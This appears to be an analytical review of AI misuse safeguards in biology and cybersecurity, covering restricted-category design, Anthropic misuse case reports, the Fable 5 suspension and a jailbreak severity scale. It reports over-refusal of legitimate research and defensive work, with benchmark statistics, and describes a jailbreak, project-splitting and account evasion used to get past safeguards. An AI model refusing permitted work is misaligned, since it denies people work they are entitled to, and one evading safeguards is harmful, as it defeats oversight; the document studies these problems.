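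Very narrow categories have little text to train on. Virology as a whole supplied only 0.25% of the training data in the larger experiment, and a single type of laboratory task would supply far less. In principle, 20 modules would allow more than a million configurations, so a developer is more likely to run out of text and reliable labels than of configurations.

The experiments show that developers can separate one field from another, at least in small models, and provide some evidence that they can separate neighbouring fields such as medicine and biology. They haven't shown that anyone can split a field like virology into dangerous and useful parts. Only Li and colleagues measured the loss of useful knowledge closest to the hazardous material, and it was severe. Their method is old and fairly crude, and training a model with separate modules from the start might do better.

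In a direct test, experts would pick out the virology papers that describe the most concerning dual-use methods. Researchers could give those papers their own module in a model, delete that module, and then test the model on the concerning methods as well as on vaccines, diagnosis and ordinary laboratory work. If the model did badly on the concerning methods but still did well on the rest, supporters of narrow definitions would have much better evidence that dangerous skills can be separated from useful ones inside a model.

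Until someone does this, a developer that wants to remove knowledge would be safer assuming it has to remove a broad category. GRAM could make that less of a problem, because the developer could switch virology back on for a verified laboratory without training another model. The developer would still have to retrain to change what the category covers, and an unverified student would lose introductory virology along with everything else in the module.

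## Whether narrow definitions leave gaps that matter

A developer that blocks requests can define its categories more finely than one that removes knowledge, but narrow categories may miss some dangerous requests. The developer may not have thought to list a threat, or a user may present a listed task as ordinary work. An attacker might also split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless, or a new model might be capable enough to make a previously harmless task dangerous. A better list would help with only some of these problems.

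### Threats that nobody listed

A list of hazardous skills can't include a weapon its writers haven't thought of. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which proposes a test for systems that watch for misuse, treats the full set of harmful intentions as "unknowable in advance". Dividing the existing categories more finely doesn't help, because an unforeseen threat isn't in any of them. A broader category might happen to include it. For example, a block on all of toxicology would cover a toxin that nobody has made yet, but it would also cover research on antivenoms.

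The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by combining lists with a general rule. Its three schedules list chemicals that states chose for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Inspectors use the schedules to determine what to check, but the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019).

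The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by a general purpose criterion, which depends on what a chemical is for and not on any list. The OPCW text of the treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. People may have such chemicals for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, but only in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

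The treaty needed this rule in March 2018, when an attacker used an unlisted nerve agent, a novichok, against a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second incident that year killed someone. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the schedules had not changed since 1997, even though published sources had alleged that Soviet scientists worked on novichoks. The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add these agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. It was the first change to the treaty and was difficult to negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*.

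The general rule always covered novichoks, so using one as a weapon was illegal before any schedule named it. But the rule didn't prevent the attack. Kelle thinks the episode shows the limits of using lists to apply a general prohibition, and recommends that the treaty's members reaffirm and clarify this purpose-based rule.

AI developers also combine broad and narrow rules. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits designing weapons of any kind, while its classifiers screen for particular subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude to support conventional weapons programmes. In one of them, the safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The policy still gave Anthropic grounds to ban the accounts, but by the time it banned that group, the group had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.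 Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

The comparison with the treaty does not extend to enforcement. The treaty's general rule still covers chemicals that aren't on a schedule, and NACWC notes that verification extends to facilities making certain unlisted chemicals. But if a classifier doesn't recognise a request as restricted, the user normally gets an answer, and the developer can apply its general policy only afterwards. Inspectors can also learn something about purpose from quantities, since a factory would struggle to explain tonnes of a poison with no civilian use. A model's answer has no comparable quantity, and a user can copy it freely.

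Developers do have one advantage over the treaty's 193 members, which is that they can change their lists without negotiating with anyone.

### Dangerous work that looks ordinary

A broad list is harder to evade with a disguised request, which is one reason Anthropic blocked most of biology in Fable 5. The September report is the best public evidence of how hard it is to tell dangerous work from ordinary research. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons before.

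Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Three involved viruses, and two involved venoms or toxins. In one case, the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, which led to an investigation. In another, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined this work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

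The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers also largely didn't impede the venom and toxin projects. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifiers were meant to keep novices from making known weapons, while these users were professionals studying novel compounds that could become either drugs or poisons.

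Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It was suspicious of the first grant application partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes the company's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, went further and called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which the published details don't establish.

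These cases are a problem for any system that relies on professional credentials. The scientists had relevant expertise and, in several cases, institutional backing, so a credential check might have admitted them. Anthropic was concerned about who would use the research and about attempts to conceal it. Even an honest scientist may not know who will use their research. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

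Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology skills is through programmes for trusted users, supported by information about accounts and institutions. The cases are good evidence that a request can't be judged by its content alone, but weaker evidence that such programmes would work, because the researchers had already evaded the company's restrictions on where people can use Claude. After one ban, the operator of a platform serving such researchers regained access within days.

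Judging people by their institution would also exclude a lot of harmless science. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian work.

It is hard to say how much these gaps mattered. Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for dual-use work, and explicitly not as evidence of an imminent threat. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos.

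### Projects divided into harmless-looking parts

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that a developer can't detect a divided project by judging each prompt on its own and needs to look for patterns across requests and users.

A harmful project may consist entirely of harmless parts, and finer categories would not catch it. Broader categories could stop it only by blocking the ordinary work it includes. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a buyer for a Russian design bureau sent requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic says each seemed mundane on its own. A rule broad enough to catch them would block much of a normal purchasing department's work.

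Monitoring a whole project is a better answer. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, an AI agent carrying out a harmful project typically takes smaller harmful actions several steps before the last one. A monitor that detects these actions may be able to stop the project before it is complete.

To monitor for misuse, the developer has to keep records of what users ask, which many businesses don't want. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, but with Fable 5.1 it again let eligible business customers use the model without retention. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and says the new system will prevent misuse just as well. If it does, developers will find it much easier to monitor use while protecting privacy.

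Even with good records, a developer may not know which requests belong together. In the smallpox-related case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated the account as one person could mistake their combined requests for a single project. Someone can also split a project between two developers so that neither sees all of it. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI developers, which helps once someone has noticed a problem.

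### Categories that models outgrow

A list can also become too narrow as models improve, even if its wording stays the same. This happened with the 2025 safeguards, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team described as "narrowly focused" on certain weapons tasks. Tests had shown that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so leaving advanced research on novel toxins off the list added little risk. By September 2026, Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

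Some gaps arise because a developer leaves a known task off the list after deciding that its model is too weak to make the task dangerous. The developer can write down which test result would change that decision and repeat the test with each new model. A broader list gives the developer some extra time, since it may already include skills the next model will have, but people lose access to those skills before there is any danger. A finer list gives the developer more decisions to review for each model and more chances to miss one. Revising the list is still the right remedy for these gaps, as long as testing keeps up with new models.

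### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a report of a single way around the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

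The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the concern was about a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

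Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration.

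Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin and involved only routine defensive work. That describes finding the vulnerabilities better than it does the demonstration, because automatic exploit generation is on Anthropic's own list of cyber activities it aims to block. The safeguards failed at least once if the test is whether the model did something on the restricted list, but if the test is uplift, an attacker gained nothing, since other models could do the same.

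The government has said less in public about its reasons. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

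Fable 5 returned with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Closing a gap that Anthropic considered minor therefore meant more false positives for programmers.

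The episode still offers some support for safety margins, because someone who gets only slightly past a classifier reaches the requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones. But a margin can't help with an unlisted threat that looks nothing like the restricted content, and it gives little protection against a jailbreak that disables the classifier across a whole field.

### Rating narrow and general failures

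Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

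| Axis | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
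| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

A jailbreak's breadth matters because most attacks have several steps. If an attacker needs help with six restricted tasks, a jailbreak that unlocks one leaves five still to unlock, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, could unlock all six at once. In one of Anthropic's examples, the highest rating goes to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

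A narrow jailbreak can still rate highly because assessors add the four scores, so a zero for breadth doesn't make the total zero. Assessors can also raise the final level, for example if a narrow technique reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, but they can never lower it. A zero for capability gain, however, ends the assessment and puts the jailbreak at level 0. The Amazon finding would presumably be rated level 0, based on Anthropic's account of what other models could do.

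Anthropic had an interest in that result, since it drafted the scale during a dispute over its own product. But the idea has spread beyond the company. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easily someone can deploy them, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

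Anthropic designed its scale for cybersecurity. Breadth may be a worse guide in biology, where a well-equipped team might need help with only one step and a developer can't undo the harm by patching the classifier afterwards.

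## What over-blocking costs and how it is measured

When a developer closes a gap in its safeguards, it often blocks more harmless requests too, as happened when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier. Researchers now have several ways to count wrongful refusals, but they know much less about how those refusals harm the people who get them.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers test for wrongful refusal by writing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting the share a model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sorts such requests into 18 types, including words with two meanings, figurative language and historical discussion, and uses them to train models to rely less on alarming words. A good test also includes harmful requests,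 because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Two early tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, cover many subjects. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts and OR-Bench has 80,000, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). Among the 32 models in OR-Bench's original results, those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

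Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of them and complied with 0.16% of harmful prompts. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

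Most of these models are small and old, so their rates are a poor guide to current frontier models. But they suggest some developers can reduce both kinds of error at once.

### Biology

Recent biology tests suggest very different rates of wrongful refusal. When Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts on 52 models, most models answered more than 98%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode". Anthropic's models were the main exceptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest prompts, at 76.3%. Most of the prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were about subjects, such as biosafety, that are close to dangerous ones, so clearer definitions at that boundary could help.

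Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also became safer without refusing many more harmless prompts. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% on high-risk prompts and changed by no more than about two percentage points on harmless ones.

RefusalBench tests whether models help with protein design. Each of its 47 tasks comes in three versions with different targets, and the harmless version involves an ordinary human protein. Some models that did well on BioTIER did very badly on RefusalBench.

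| Model | Harmless BioTIER prompts refused | Harmless RefusalBench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% |

BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual, while many of RefusalBench's ask for a research procedure. Refusal rates also vary by task within RefusalBench. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure, but all of those about making a protein more stable. A test with a larger share of stability prompts would therefore show a higher refusal rate for the same models.

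Weidener and colleagues also measure how well a model distinguishes dual-use prompts from harmless ones, by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 scored highest, refusing 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3% of harmless ones. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 scored much lower because it refused 76.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 33.3% for Opus 4.6. The measure counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, even though those prompts describe legitimate research, so a developer that chose to help with such research would score lower.

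*BioSecBench-Refusal* uses longer tasks that AI agents carry out with data files and software. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, agents refused between 7% and 74% of 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Most combinations refused these tasks more often than they refused fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. The developers' filters caused most of the refusals. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. The paper suggests that the filters may react more to a request's wording than to its biology.

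The benchmark's creators warn that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a developer may have intended some of these refusals.

### Cybersecurity

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) introduced a "false refusal rate" for cybersecurity, which measures how often a model refuses benign prompts that may look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. *PurpCode* (2025) notes that the set has 750 prompts and that its original grader matched text patterns, which is less accurate than having a language model judge the answers. *PurpCode* also adds XSCode, a set of 589 shorter coding prompts on which a model succeeds only if it answers with secure code.

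Prompts from people defending real computers are better evidence of what defenders experience. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of requests overall.

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
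|---|---|
| Making systems more secure ("hardening") | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who said they had permission more often than those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as signs of an attack because attackers make them too. If so, developers have another reason to rely on trusted access.

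The true rates are probably lower, because the software that counted refusals also counted vague advice. In a sample of 200 responses, it classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified only 35% as refusals. The models also date from 2024.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on both attack and defence. Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of a set of hacking exercises, but only 5 of 93 runs that involved investigating a recorded attack on a company. Anthropic meant to block exploit development, so most of the 117 refusals were probably intended. The results suggest that Anthropic's classifiers could distinguish this kind of investigation from attacking fairly well, even in July, when their safety margin was still very wide.

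### Why published rates can't be compared directly

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and Cunningham and colleagues reported that their classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests. BioTIER's rates cover only biology prompts that SecureBio selected. Ranking these figures makes no sense because they have different denominators.

Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions of 20 requests each. 4% of the sessions are about biology, and the service blocks one request in each of those. The developer then improves its classifier and cuts the number of blocked sessions by 85%.

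| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a block | 4,000 | 600 |
| Share of all sessions | 4% | 0.6% |
| Share of biology sessions | 100% | 15% |
| Share of all requests | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Before the change, the developer could truthfully report that it blocked 0.2% of requests, although every biology user had run into a block. Even after the block rate in biology fell to 15%, one group of users could have gained nothing. If 600 of the biology sessions came from professional researchers, the developer might still be blocking all 600.

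As with Anthropic's August revision, the 85% cut doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. The number of blocks can also fall because users take their biology questions elsewhere.

People confuse these measures. SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who took Anthropic's figure to mean a false-positive rate of about 5% and found far more blocks when testing legitimate security prompts. Anthropic's figure included both correct and mistaken blocks, and most sessions had nothing to do with security. The practitioner's experience and Anthropic's figure could therefore both be accurate.

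Tests also differ in what they count as a refusal. BioTIER counts an answer as a refusal if it gives only general information instead of what the user asked for, but not if it gives the requested information with warnings. On RefusalBench's harmless prompts, models refused 20% of the time and gave only partial or indirect help roughly another 18% of the time, so counting those answers as failures would nearly double the failure rate.

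### Delay and abandoned work

A block can delay a user by a few seconds or end a project, but these tests count either one as a single refusal. None of the studies above measured how much time users lost, and the evidence on delay is mostly testimony. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, someone doing diabetes research complains that Astra pauses for extra thought on every turn and occasionally blocks completely benign requests. The user plans to go back to Claude and says researchers in small labs often can't get the business accounts that would give them more access.

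Refusals are more disruptive when an agent is doing the work. A person can rephrase a question or do one step by hand, but an agent may stop. Weidener and colleagues cite a protein-design test in which three of six leading models refused every task. Even a low refusal rate adds up over a long project. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of refusing each of ten necessary steps, it would fail to finish about 40% of projects.

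It is less clear how often refusals lead people to abandon research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's creators, on using frontier AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". An Effective Altruism Forum post, *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, raises a similar concern about disease prevention. These accounts are believable, given the refusal rates in the tests, but annoyed people are more likely to post about their experience. A study that followed a group of researchers could measure how many dropped a project, switched to another model or lost only a few minutes.

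### Whether attackers gain an advantage

Security professionals complain too. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force says that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

Campbell and colleagues argue that such refusals give attackers an advantage, because attackers can choose unrestricted models while defenders have to follow their employers' rules. The hacking exercises run by Kassianik and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this argument. The open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused and solved 86.4% of the challenges, so an attacker who can't use Fable 5 has a capable alternative.

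But this doesn't show that defenders are falling behind attackers. Some defenders can use DeepSeek too, and Fable 5's restrictions also keep its strongest cyber skills from attackers. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have tested this directly, but they don't report the result. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security leaders feared weaker defence after the government's June order, but they were worried about losing the model altogether.

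Verifying users can reduce over-blocking of defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking exercises before Kassianik and colleagues' account passed an OpenAI identity check, and 87.2% afterwards. The check probably explains much of this difference, though the runs took place at different times and the model's score on the defensive test fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Verified users can still be blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* warns that the company's classifiers may block approved security work at every tier.

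### When an older model answers instead

Defenders of a broad block can reply that sending blocked requests to a capable older model keeps most of the harm from over-blocking small. This is probably true for everyday questions.

The defensive test partly supports this argument. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that served as Fable 5's fallback at the time, scored 93.9%, while Fable 5 scored 88.4%. A defender redirected to Opus 4.8 for this kind of investigation might therefore have lost nothing. Opus 4.8 also solved 76.2% of the hacking exercises that Fable 5 refused.

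However, the defensive test uses a public dataset, and Opus 4.8 may have learned some of the answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models the questions without the attack data or any tools, Opus 4.8 scored 50%, compared with 14.6% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8's lead on the full test may come from memory, so the result is weak evidence that the older model is as good as Fable 5 at investigating a new attack.

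A fallback also helps only if the older model answers. In BioSecBench-Refusal, Anthropic's Opus models refused routine research tasks most often, so a biologist whom Fable 5 sent to Opus 4.8 could be blocked again. For biology, Fable 5 now falls back to Opus 5, which may behave differently.

Anthropic could measure more directly how much worse the fallback model's answers are, because Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It could take a sample of harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked, have both Mythos 5 and the fallback model answer them, and ask specialists to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
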